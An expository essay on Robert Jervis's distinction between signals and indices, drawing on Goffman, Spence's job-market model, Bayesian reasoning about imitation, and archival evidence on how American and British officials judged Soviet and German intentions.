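# Signals and Indices: How Observers Judge Another Actor's Intentions

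## Signals, indices and why observers discount what is meant for them

Governments cannot observe each other's intentions directly, so they infer them from what the other side says and does. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) divided that evidence into two kinds, signals and indices. The distinction comes from the study of diplomacy and war, but a pedestrian watching a driverless car faces the same problem, as does a developer testing an AI model that may have noticed the test.

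Suppose a government announces that it wants peace with its neighbour. In the same month, its army moves its bridging equipment, which it would need to cross the border river, to a depot far inland. The army does this at night and expects nobody abroad to notice, but the neighbour's intelligence service finds out. Most observers would give the move more weight than the announcement. A government planning an attack has as much reason to talk of peace as one that wants peace, perhaps more, but it has little reason to send its bridging equipment away when it thinks nobody is looking. In Jervis's terms, the announcement is a signal, and the neighbour will probably treat the move as an index.

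### The two definitions

Jervis defined signals as statements or actions "the meaning of which are established by tacit or explicit understanding" between the parties. An index is a statement or action that carries some inherent evidence, because observers believe it is "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom Jervis mentored, quote both definitions in a roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. They add that an actor, by definition, sends a signal to change how the receiver sees it. Indices are more immediately useful for working out the actor's type, meaning its underlying character, such as whether it is benign or hostile.

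Both definitions cover statements as well as actions. A letter from one minister to another is only words, but a foreign intelligence service that intercepts it may treat it as an index, because the ministers were writing for each other. Many actions, in turn, are signals. Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs, in an essay for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), discuss Jervis's example of strategic bombers in the Cold War. When a superpower dispersed its bombers, its rival understood this as a step closer to nuclear war. Jervis held that this meaning was largely a convention. The United States could have established a different one, for instance by announcing that flying a flag with a mushroom cloud on it over a missile base meant that it took a crisis very seriously.

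Goddard and Krebs also cite another scholar's view that dispersing the bombers had no military significance. That view is slightly overstated, because scattered bombers are harder to destroy on the ground. An observer with this in mind could read the move as an index of preparation for war, so the same action can be both a signal and an index.

### The observer decides what counts as an index

Jervis required only that the observer believe in the link between an index and the actor's intentions, not that the link be real. So two observers can disagree about whether the same behaviour is an index.

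*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. Some policymakers believe in diversionary war, the theory that leaders start conflicts abroad to draw attention away from trouble at home. They see unrest as a trustworthy index of coming aggression, since a government is unlikely to stir up its own population just to mislead foreigners. A colleague who rejects the theory would learn nothing about the rival's foreign policy from the same reports. More generally, Jervis said in an interview quoted by Yarhi-Milo that observers interpret even costly behaviour differently, because some see a correlation where others see none or see a different one.

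An observer's theory can also cause errors to which the actor contributed little. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes how British opponents of appeasement in the 1930s overestimated the German bomber force. Germany seemed to be building more than its defence required, which suggested that it was aggressive. But the German air force existed mainly to support ground troops, and the British had also overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. Germany did exaggerate its air strength, but Jervis attributes most of the error to British preconceptions. The anti-appeasers were still right about Hitler, which shows that observers can reach a correct judgment from faulty evidence.

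An actor that knows what evidence the observer relies on can also supply that evidence. The result is a manipulated index, which the observer takes for an index but the actor has arranged for the observer to see. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) describes one such case, the German attack on the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Stalin expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack. As long as none came, he had what looked like good evidence that no attack was near, and the Germans could provide that evidence by keeping quiet. This left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", in the words of the deception scholar Barton Whaley.

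The troops massing on the border were a harder problem because the Germans could not hide them. Instead, they made the troops look like part of an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. Jervis called this kind of move decoupling. The actor leaves its behaviour visible but tries to stop observers from drawing the usual inference about its intentions. Both parts of the German scheme relied on what Stalin was already inclined to think, which fits Jervis's general remark that ingenious deceptions rarely work unless they match the target's existing beliefs.

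### Schelling and Goffman

In the War on the Rocks interview *When the world's at stake*, Jervis traced his dissertation topic to a conference on deterrence at Berkeley in about 1964, where he heard the economist Thomas Schelling speak. Schelling studied bargaining between parties who each act in anticipation of what the other will do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he observed that a player's manoeuvres may be ambiguous, or even deliberately deceptive, and still "have an evidential quality that mere speech has not". He thought observers were right to study manoeuvres even though people fake them.

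The other source was the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote about face-to-face encounters. In *Presentation of self in everyday life*, Goffman (1959) separated the expression that a person "gives" from the expression that he "gives off". A person gives expression through words and similar symbols, which he uses openly and only to convey what everyone knows they mean. The expression he gives off is much broader and includes any action that others "can treat as symptomatic of the actor". If a dinner guest praises the meal but leaves half of it uneaten, the praise is expression given and the uneaten food is expression given off.

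Jervis's two categories follow this pair closely, including in the role they give the observer. According to Goffman, others can learn a person's real attitudes only indirectly, through what he avows or through "what appears to be involuntary expressive behavior". But behavior that appears involuntary can be deliberate. A guest who knows that the host is watching the plate can clear it, and a host who knows that guests know this will look for something else. Goffman worked out this regress of moves and counter-moves in later writing.

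Jervis sent his early work on signalling to Schelling, who brought him to Harvard for two years, where he finished the book. In *How I Got Here* (2020), he thought that "signaling and deception" would have been a much better title. He also recalled that the book had interested Michael Spence, one of Schelling's doctoral students, who took up signalling in economics and later won a Nobel Prize for it. The title Jervis preferred describes the book fairly well. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler report, in the tribute that Immerman and colleagues organised, that Jervis summed up the book's driving idea as "why should we believe anything?"

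### Why an index is not simply a costly signal

Political scientists today more often speak of cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is a deliberate signal that is informative because it costs a dishonest actor more than an honest one, or benefits the dishonest actor less. In Yarhi-Milo's account of this approach, an action is costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover or severely limits what the state can do afterwards. Either a benign or a malign state could take an action that costs nothing, so observers should ignore it.

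In *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, Jack Snyder writes that Jervis originated the distinction between signals and indices, and that scholars now commonly call these cheap talk and costly signals. The translation is useful because high cost is one good reason to think that an actor means what it does. But later in the profile Snyder describes indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake", which adds a second reason that doesn't depend on cost.

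A government that invites foreign journalists to watch it cut up its missiles is sending a costly signal. It gives up real weapons, but it does so to make an impression, which makes the act a signal in Jervis's sense. A suspicious observer can ask why the government wants so badly to make that impression. Social unrest, by contrast, is an index. It may be ruinous for a country, but nobody sends it to anyone, and the damage it does is not what makes it informative to someone who believes in diversionary war. The intercepted letter between ministers is also an index, though it cost almost nothing to write. In both cases, the observer trusts a connection between the evidence and the actor's intentions that the actor did not make for the observer's benefit.

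Biologists who study how animals advertise their strength or health also distinguish costly signals from indices. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry explain that a dishonest signal is too costly to fake under costly signalling theory, and impossible to fake under the index hypothesis. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, warns anthropologists that not all honest signals are costly and that not all the costs signallers bear keep them honest. The biologists' definition of an index is narrower than Jervis's because it requires a real causal link between the animal's quality and the signal. Jervis requires only that somebody believe in the link, so the missing ultimatum was an index for Stalin in Jervis's sense but not in the biologists'.

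The other half of the translation, signals as cheap talk, underrates signals. The bomber example shows that a signal can be a large and expensive military action. In a passage that Goddard and Krebs quote, Jervis also wrote that decision-makers rarely accept another government's account of its motives at face value but almost never ignore it. An actor that defines a situation quickly and consistently can often at least persuade the other side that the actor does see the situation that way, which may be enough. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) later presented a formal model of crisis bargaining in which a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm. In that model, even costless diplomatic statements can change how an adversary perceives the speaker's intentions.

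### Discounting

To discount a piece of behaviour is to give it less weight as evidence because the actor may have produced it for the observer or for some other motive. Discounting can be reasonable. For example, a government's statement deserves little weight if a hostile government would have said the same thing.

Discounting is a serious obstacle for an actor trying to reassure another that its intentions are benign. Yarhi-Milo expects decision-makers who already hold hawkish views of an adversary to resist even costly reassurance. They may decide that the adversary is trying to deceive them, or they may accept that the action is real but attribute it to economic troubles or domestic politics, and so not treat it as evidence about the adversary's foreign policy. The same people are likely to take costly hostile actions seriously, because those fit what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo's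 hypothesis allows for observers who do not change their beliefs at all, whereas a Bayesian observer, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, would change them at least a little in response to unexpected evidence.

The appeal to another motive is the more damaging of the two, because observers can make it even about actions taken in secret. Although nobody staged the withdrawal of the bridging equipment, a wary neighbour can still suppose that the bridges needed repair.

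Some observers go further and disregard whole classes of evidence. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis distinguishes two inferences that a government might draw when another state carries out a threat or backs away from it. The government may revise that state's "signaling reputation", its reputation for doing what it says it will do. Or it may disregard everything that state said, along with any other signal that is easy to manipulate, and look only at whether it stood firm, compromised or retreated. If most governments reason in the second way, a state can still warn others of what it would do anyway, but it cannot make a threat believable by publicly committing to it.

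Jervis shows why even past conduct may be a performance for observers. In 1975, just after the American evacuation of Indochina, the United States used force to free the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. By his account, Washington was anxious to use force because it wanted to show that the evacuation did not mean it would abandon its other interests. An observer who understands this motive can expect a show of firmness after any retreat, and will then learn little from it about how the state would behave when it has nothing to prove. Jervis compares this to a poker player who has just been caught bluffing. The other players may call his next bet because he bluffs a lot, or fold because he knows bluffing is no longer safe. Jervis did not claim to know which inference governments usually draw.

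Actors who mean well are poorly placed to foresee this. Jervis found that statesmen generally think their intentions are clear, especially when those intentions are not expansionist, so they seldom try to see their actions as an adversary would. In the autumn of 1950, as American forces advanced in North Korea, American leaders had no plan to threaten China and thought everyone could see this. But China feared that an American conquest of North Korea would endanger it, and entered the war.

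### Behaviour meant to be read

One response is to make good intentions easier to see. Roboticists call behaviour legible when an actor chooses it so that an observer can infer its goal quickly and correctly. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups can take the shortest path, but for the first half of the movement this looks much like a reach for the right-hand cup. If the arm swings wide to the left instead, the movement is less efficient but makes the goal clear to a person across the table. That person has no reason to suspect that the movement is meant to mislead, but rivals suspect each other from the start, and a deceiver might exaggerate a movement in just the same way.

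Suppose the government with the bridging equipment learns that its night-time move reassured the neighbour. The next time, it sends the same equipment just as far inland, but by daylight, along an open road, when it knows a satellite is overhead. The neighbour had two possible reasons to trust the first move: it was not staged for observers, and the army could not cross the river until it brought the bridges back. Only the second reason still applies. An observer who separates the two should continue to give the move some weight, but one who suspects it was staged may dismiss it altogether. The example raises the question of whether behaviour loses what made it convincing when an actor designs it for others to read.

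## What theory predicts about behaviour meant to be read

An observer should give a staged move less weight only to the extent that a hostile actor would have staged it too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, makes this exact. The observer takes its prior, the odds it gave to the actor being benign before it saw the behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a benign actor is to show the behaviour as a hostile one.

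### How imitation weakens a display

Suppose an observer cannot tell 100 benign actors from 100 hostile ones, so the odds that any one of them is benign are even. Ninety of the benign actors and ten of the hostile ones then show some cooperative behaviour, such as opening their military bases to inspectors. Benign actors are nine times as likely to show it, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Of the 100 actors who show it, 90 are benign, and the observer should now be 90% confident that any one of them is benign.

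Then the hostile actors find out what the observer is looking for. If half of the 90 who did not show the behaviour start to imitate it, 55 hostile actors now show it alongside the 90 benign ones, and the observer's confidence that an actor showing it is benign should be only 90 in 145, or about 62%. If all of them imitate it, the figure is 90 in 190, or about 47%. The behaviour is then slight evidence that the actor is hostile, because all the hostile actors show it and a few benign ones don't.

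An observer who was suspicious from the start, and gave the actor only a 10% chance of being benign, ends up much lower in each case:

| Hostile actors who show the behaviour | Likelihood ratio | Observer who began at 50% benign | Observer who began at 10% benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 55% | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 47% | 9% |

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the actor wanted to be seen. But a deliberate display tends to be weaker evidence than unstaged behaviour, because an actor who knows what the observer is looking for can supply it, and hostile actors have a reason to. Benign actors can do little to offset this. If the ten benign actors who had not shown the behaviour now did, the 62% would rise only to 65%.

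The observer also has to know how common imitation is, which is usually the hard part. An observer who still uses a ratio of 9 after half of the hostile actors have learned to imitate the display will expect one in ten displays to come from a hostile actor, when the real share is almost four in ten. An observer who assumes that every hostile actor imitates, when none do, will turn away 90 benign actors to keep out ten hostile ones.

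Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, describes the same process in butterflies. Some poisonous species have bright colours that warn birds off, and some edible species have evolved to look like them. When the imitators are few, a bird that bites a bright butterfly will probably get a bad meal and learn to avoid the colours. As the imitators multiply, more birds get a good meal, and eventually the colours protect neither group.

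### Spence's model

Dishonest actors may imitate a display less if it costs them more than it costs honest actors. The standard model of this comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Applicants in Group I have a productivity of 1, and those in Group II have a productivity of 2. Anyone can acquire education, but a level y of it costs a member of Group I y and a member of Group II only y/2, counting strain as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example.

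The employer believes that everyone with education of at least y\* belongs to Group II and that everyone else belongs to Group I. It therefore pays a wage of 2 to applicants with at least y\* and 1 to the rest. The wage rises only at y\*, so each applicant chooses an education level of either 0 or y\*.

- A member of Group I will choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means that y\* must be greater than 1.
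- A member of Group II will choose y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means that y\* must be less than 2.

When 1 < y\* < 2, the groups separate and the employer's belief turns out to be true. At y\* = 1.5, for instance, a Group I applicant would net 0.5 by studying but gets 1 by not studying, while a Group II applicant nets 1.25 by studying.

The applicants in this model know what the employer rewards, and they study to get it. The employer can know this and still learn exactly which group each applicant belongs to. So a wholly deliberate signal can keep its full value as evidence even when the observer knows it is deliberate, but only if the cost of sending it differs by type.

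A signal also needs an available level that one group will choose and the other won't. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not deter Group I and three would cost Group II too much, so the signal would fail even though the two groups' costs still differed.

Spence also found less encouraging outcomes in the same market. In one, half the applicants belong to Group I, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to anyone without it. If y\* is below 0.5, everybody gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. Yet anyone who stopped would be worse off, because the employer would take them to be from Group I. Some diplomatic courtesies may be like this, in that a government gains no trust by observing them but would alarm others by omitting them.

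The observer's expectations can also keep honest actors from signalling at all. If the two groups are equal in size and the employer treats uneducated applicants as an average mixture, it pays them 1.5. A Group II applicant who studied to level 1.5 would keep only 1.25 after the cost of studying, so nobody studies, although that same level separated the groups perfectly under the employer's earlier belief. Even when signalling does separate the groups, it leaves honest applicants worse off than if it did not exist. Without signalling everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than a Group II applicant ever keeps after the cost of studying in a separating market.

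Spence took the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis, as he acknowledges in a footnote, but defined them differently. For Spence, an index is an observable attribute that the person cannot alter, such as age or a past criminal record, and a signal is one that the person can. The night-time withdrawal of the bridging equipment is an index in Jervis's sense but would be a signal in Spence's, because the army could have left the equipment where it was.

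One of Spence's cases falls between a signal and an index. A loan applicant could buy a house to look reliable, but the house would cost far more than the better loan is worth, so applicants do not do this. Spence concluded that house ownership in effect becomes an index in that market.

Spence's indices, which are fixed attributes such as sex, can matter even when they reveal nothing about the person. In one version of the model, men and women are equally productive and face the same education costs, yet the employer may come to require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women, and the results of hiring then confirm the beliefs behind both requirements. By the same logic, an actor from a distrusted category might have to give up more than others to be believed, even if it is no more likely to be hostile.

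An observer's response to a message can keep the message fairly honest even when a false message is as easy to send as a true one, provided the two sides have some interest in common. Trager gives the example of an airline hiring for two jobs, pilot and flight steward. Any applicant can claim many hours of flying experience, but one who lies may end up at the controls of an aeroplane, so the claim carries some information. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk conveys nothing.

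### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly in international politics. A leader sinks costs by incurring them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to incur costs later if they don't follow through, usually by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment audience costs.

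Leaders in Fearon's models never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. That result depends on treating the two methods separately, but real military measures often combine them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation sinks costs, because the state must pay for it whatever happens, and also ties hands, because it improves the state's chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. Some states do bluff in Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, so even an expensive mobilisation may leave the other side unsure whether the state will fight.

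Theorists worked out both methods mainly for threats, where the sender wants to look willing to fight. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that on the whole they do not work as well for a sender that wants to look harmless.

Tying one's hands is an attractive way to make a threat because an honest sender loses nothing by it. A leader who promises voters to fight, and will do so, never faces the penalty for backing down. Arming costs money, but a state that means to fight recovers some of that cost in military strength. A bluffer recovers much less because it does not intend to use the weapons.

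A state that sincerely wants to reassure another usually has to give something up. If it cuts its army, it becomes weaker against the state it is trying to reassure and against any third state that threatens it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has suggested that a leader could try to tie their own hands by publicly embracing pacifism, but this would also restrict the leader in dealing with other, dangerous neighbours. The leader also cannot count on voters to enforce a promise of restraint, because a hawkish public may be glad to see it broken.

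Buying weapons that are useful only for defence is weak evidence of peaceful intentions if those weapons are also the most efficient ones to buy. They would cost a peaceful state nothing extra, but many hostile states would buy them too.

A display that is burdensome to make also deters some benign actors, which weakens it as evidence. If only 30 of the 100 benign actors make the display, while ten hostile actors still do, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, and an observer who starts at even odds moves to 75% instead of 90%. The absence of the display is also very weak evidence of hostility, because an actor who does not make it is still 44% likely to be benign, compared with 10% in the original example.

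The other large obstacle Yoder identifies is time. A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because open hostility could provoke stronger states to hold it back. An observer would therefore expect either type of rising state to cooperate. In the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to keep its economy growing undisturbed.

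A rising state's threats, by contrast, are easier to believe, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger.

Yoder leaves room for reassurance, and the observer can provide some of the remedies. A declining state could apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile riser gains less by pretending. It could also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there once nothing restrains it. Withdrawal is risky because it makes the observer or its friends more vulnerable, but it produces better evidence, since good behaviour reveals more about an actor that was free to behave badly.

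### A display limited by the body

A faker may also be physically unable to produce a display. Displays that can't be faked for this reason are indices in the biologists' sense, a category that Donath credits to John Maynard Smith and David Harper.

Tigers mark their territory by scratching tree trunks, and the height of the marks shows other tigers how big the owner is. A tiger rears up on its hind legs and scratches as high as it can, well above its normal standing height. This exaggerates its size, but every tiger has the same reason to stretch and can reach only as high as its body allows, so the largest tigers still leave the highest marks. Rivals would probably underestimate a tiger that scratched at shoulder height.

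For the biologists, an index can be a display that evolved to be seen, whereas Jervis's typical index is something the actor did not arrange for the observer. The tiger's scratches show that behaviour meant to be read, even when exaggerated, can remain excellent evidence if everybody exaggerates it up to a limit that depends on the quality being judged.

Displays that are hard to fake are much harder to find for intentions. A small tiger cannot scratch bark high on a tree, but no comparable limit prevents a hostile government from acting in a friendly way. A government can physically demonstrate that it is unable to do harm for now, for example by showing that its army has no bridging equipment. This gives a neighbour a little reassurance about an attack this week, but less information about the government's plans for next year.

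### Does the regress end?

In *Strategic Interaction* (1969), Goffman described what happens when neither a signal's cost nor the sender's body shows whether the signal is honest, and each side tries to outthink the other. He drew on espionage as well as everyday life to describe what he called expression games, in which observer and subject both create false evidence and uncover real evidence. The game starts when the observer reads behaviour that the subject did not direct at anyone. The subject notices and makes a control move, shaping what the observer will see. The observer suspects this and makes an uncovering move, such as an interrogation, a physical examination or spying. The subject may then make a counter-uncovering move, anticipating the check and arranging for it to produce the result the subject wants.

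Goffman had already seen this whole sequence on the Shetland island where he did his early fieldwork. A neighbour coming for tea would put on a warm smile just before he reached the door. The cottages were dark inside and the ground around them was open, so the family could watch him approach from indoors and see the smile appear. Some visitors realised this and began to smile while still a long way from the house.

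Once the subject knows which check the observer relies on, the subject has the most to gain by tampering with that check. Goffman concluded that an observer should be suspicious of evidence precisely because it seems incorruptible. If observers took this advice literally, they could never trust anything, and an honest visitor who smiled all the way from the road would get no credit for it.

Goffman was less pessimistic about ordinary life. His 1959 book describes "a potentially infinite cycle of concealment, discovery, false revelation, and rediscovery", but he expected the observer to stay ahead. Smith (2006), in *Erving Goffman*, explains Goffman's reasoning. The observer can monitor both what a person says and what he gives off, while the person can be confident of controlling only what he says. Goffman also thought people were better at seeing through studied casualness than at producing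 it. He based this judgment on watching people face to face, and it may not apply to a government department, which has months to prepare a deception and no facial expression to control.

Goffman's theoretical starting point was much grimmer. In *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Jaworski (2019) recounts a 1964 conference where Goffman told an audience that included several nuclear strategists that analysis should begin with "implacable, ungovernable, dishonest enemies" and work back. Daniel Ellsberg, then known as a strategic analyst, asked why. It was a fair question, because the starting point affects the conclusions. Between total enemies, only the limits of what each can fake or detect can stop the cycle. But most actors who try to reassure each other have something to gain from being understood.

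Game theorists deal with the regress by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of behaviour and beliefs that neither side would want to change even if it knew what the other was doing. Further reasoning about what the other side knows then changes nothing. In Spence's separating market, which is one such equilibrium, a Group I applicant may understand the employer's reasoning perfectly and still be better off not faking. In another equilibrium, every applicant studies and the employer cannot tell the groups apart, so an end to the regress does not guarantee that the observer will learn the truth.

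The cycle can also settle between these extremes, for example when observers cooperate only with actors they think at least two-thirds likely to be benign, and hostile actors lose something by imitating the display but less than they gain by being trusted. In the original example, with the observer at even odds, actors who show the display meet that standard as long as no more than 45 of the 100 hostile actors show it. Another hostile actor can profit by joining in while the number is below 45, but once it passes 45, observers stop cooperating and the imitators have wasted their effort. The number of imitators should therefore stay around 45. Observers will be right to trust the display somewhat, though they will be wrong about a third of the time.

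In practice, the cycle is likely to pause and then resume. A new technology can restart it by making a difficult display easy to fake, or by giving the observer a check that the subject has not prepared for.

### Three grounds for discounting

Two observers who both refuse to be reassured may have quite different reasons, and an actor that answers the wrong one will get nowhere.

The observer may think that a hostile actor would have done the same thing in order to be trusted. This is the imitation in the worked example. Evidence can support or refute this suspicion because it is a claim about what hostile actors do. The actor can respond with a display that would leave a hostile actor worse off even if it were trusted, or one that a hostile actor could not produce.

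The observer may also think that another motive explains the act, without suspecting any deception. Imagine that a budget crisis leads 95 of the 100 benign governments and 85 of the 100 hostile ones to cut their armies. An observer who sees a cut should raise the probability that the government is benign only from 50% to 53%. Even deep, permanent cuts are weak evidence here, because both types had the same reason to make them. A government that wants to show benign intentions does better to make cuts when money is plentiful.

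Motives are hard to identify partly because actors lie about them. Yoder notes that Nazi Germany said its aggression in the 1930s was meant to reunite ethnic Germans, which suggested that it would stop once they were reunited. Appeals to another motive can also make an observer too suspicious. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. American observers who assume the worst of these may be mistaking a regional dispute for a challenge to the international order.

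Finally, the observer's prior belief may be too strong for one display to overcome. An observer can agree that the behaviour is nine times as common among benign actors as among hostile ones and still not trust this actor. If the observer began with a 1% probability that the actor was benign, the display should raise it to about 8%. A second display of equal and independent weight would raise it to 45%, and a third to 88%. But displays by the same actor are seldom independent, because a hostile government that has decided to deceive will usually pass the second test for the same reason that it passed the first. A different kind of evidence would therefore be worth more than a repetition.

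A strong prior easily leads to error, though it is not an error in itself. The observer in the worked example who began at 10% should have moved to 50% when hostile actors rarely showed the behaviour. Suppose he argues instead that this actor is probably hostile, that the display is therefore probably a trick, and that he can learn nothing from it. He has used his suspicion twice, once to set his starting odds and again to set the likelihood ratio to 1, so he will stay at 10% however many displays he sees.

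## What the archives show about leaders and intelligence services

In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions to the United States, and officials in Washington disagreed about what they meant. Much of what those officials wrote is now declassified, and Yarhi-Milo used records of this kind to find out what evidence governments rely on when they judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her 2013 study drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. It covered American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency (1977–80) and Ronald Reagan's second term (1985–88), and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

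### Three theses and two tests

The study compared three theses about what observers pay attention to. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at costly actions such as joining a binding international institution, withdrawing troops from a weaker state or signing an arms control agreement. According to the capabilities thesis, they look at the strength of the adversary's forces and whether those forces are growing. An arms control agreement could matter under either thesis. Under the behaviour thesis, observers should change their minds when the adversary signs, and should cite the signing, whereas under the capabilities thesis they should wait until weapons actually disappear.

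Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis predicts that political leaders and intelligence services will rely on different evidence. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and their personal theories of how states behave. They also give weight to vivid information (concrete, personal and emotionally engaging), even when it required no sacrifice from the adversary. Intelligence services judge intentions by what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. Armies are hard to hide, and analysts can count them from year to year.

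She applied two tests to each case. In the first, covariation, she checked whether assessments changed at the time and in the direction that a thesis predicts. In the second, process tracing, she used the documents to see whether officials gave the evidence that the thesis emphasizes as their reason. The second test helps rule out coincidence. If a minister grew more suspicious of Germany in a month when the German army grew, but his papers mention only a broken promise, the army's growth probably did not change his mind.

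### Gorbachev's concessions

The Reagan case should have been easy for the behaviour thesis, because few leaders have sent such costly signals of reassurance. Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 did not yet cost him enough to count, but several later actions did:

- In 1987 he accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet side.
- In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the withdrawal began that spring.
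- During 1988 he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits, an independent judiciary, and freedom of speech and of the press.
- In December 1988 he announced a large unilateral cut in Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe.

Reagan had long believed the Soviet Union was bent on world domination, and in December 1985 he still saw no break with its past behaviour. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, largely because of the missile agreement. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and the domestic reforms then persuaded them that Soviet aims had changed. Shultz explained that leaving Afghanistan would violate the Soviet principle of "never letting go" of a communist state. At the end of the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era".

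The timing counts against the capabilities thesis. American defence officials believed throughout this period that Soviet military power was growing. They did not revise their view of the balance until late 1989, after the Soviet force cuts had begun and Reagan had left office. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds months before the cuts were announced.

Reagan also gave weight to actions that demanded very little of Moscow. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. Reagan counted this among the "real deeds" he was seeing, although Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. A hostile government that wanted an arms agreement could easily have issued the same permits. Gorbachev's compliance was plainly meant for Reagan, yet Reagan took it as sincere. It may have helped that neither man discussed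 the matter in public, so Gorbachev was not getting public credit for it.

None of this reassured Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence until late 1987. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had conceded "precisely the kind of treaty that the President had sought for seven years", but he did not think the treaty or the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. As late as 2002 he pointed out that Gorbachev remained a committed communist, which suggests that ideology was the index he trusted. The evidence on Weinberger is thinner than on the others because his private papers were still classified, so Yarhi-Milo had to rely on memoirs and interviews.

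The American intelligence agencies set out their shared view in National Intelligence Estimates. These treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical and gave two of the reasons for discounting described earlier, deception and necessity. The estimates called his arms control proposals propaganda, and one from late 1987 described a conciliatory pose meant to win friends in the developing world. According to the estimates, Gorbachev also needed a pause in the arms race because the Soviet economy was in trouble and he had to rebuild the base of Soviet military power. A special estimate in 1986 added that he feared Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

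The estimates relied on the modernisation of Soviet weapons and on forecasts of how economic problems would affect the military balance as evidence of what the Soviet leadership wanted. The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. An estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall still described the Soviet-led alliance's intentions as hostile and warned that it might attack Western Europe without provocation.

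This method had two faults. The agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which led them to overstate Soviet hostility. They also sometimes reasoned in a circle, estimating Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions and then inferring intentions from those estimates. When they did, they could hardly have found anything reassuring, because their assumptions had already shaped the evidence.

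The economic explanation was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. As in the earlier example of a budget crisis, arms cuts alone were weak evidence that intentions had changed. But a shortage of money explains competitive elections and independent courts much less well. An analyst who attributed the missile treaty to economics still had reason to treat the political reforms as separate evidence, as Shultz and Reagan did.

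Prior beliefs do not fully explain who changed their mind. At the start of his second term, Reagan's opinion of the Soviet Union was closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's, yet he ended up agreeing with Shultz. Yarhi-Milo attributes much of the difference to Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev, which gave him vivid evidence that Weinberger mostly lacked.

### Carter's advisers and Chamberlain's cabinet

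Officials in the Carter administration disagreed about how to interpret hostile Soviet acts. Early in 1978, Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out the Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had come into office with a darker view of the Soviet Union than his colleagues and concluded that it had "a larger design in mind". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were merely taking an opportunity and that their conduct was "within the bounds of acceptable competition".

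Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out the Soviet military buildup, which would have strengthened his case. This omission is useful evidence against the capabilities thesis, because a hawk who thought weapons revealed intentions would surely have mentioned the buildup.

Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed his opinion of the Soviets more dramatically than anything else they had done during his presidency. This was partly because of the scale of the invasion, but Carter also felt personally deceived, since he thought he had reached an honest understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at their summit in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Their disagreement counts against the behaviour thesis, which implies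 that observers should draw similar conclusions from the same costly action.

The intelligence agencies again looked at weapons. Those that thought the Soviet military was stronger expected the Soviet Union to act more aggressively, while those that thought it was weaker expected more moderate aims. George Tenet, a later director of the CIA, said that intelligence is "better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

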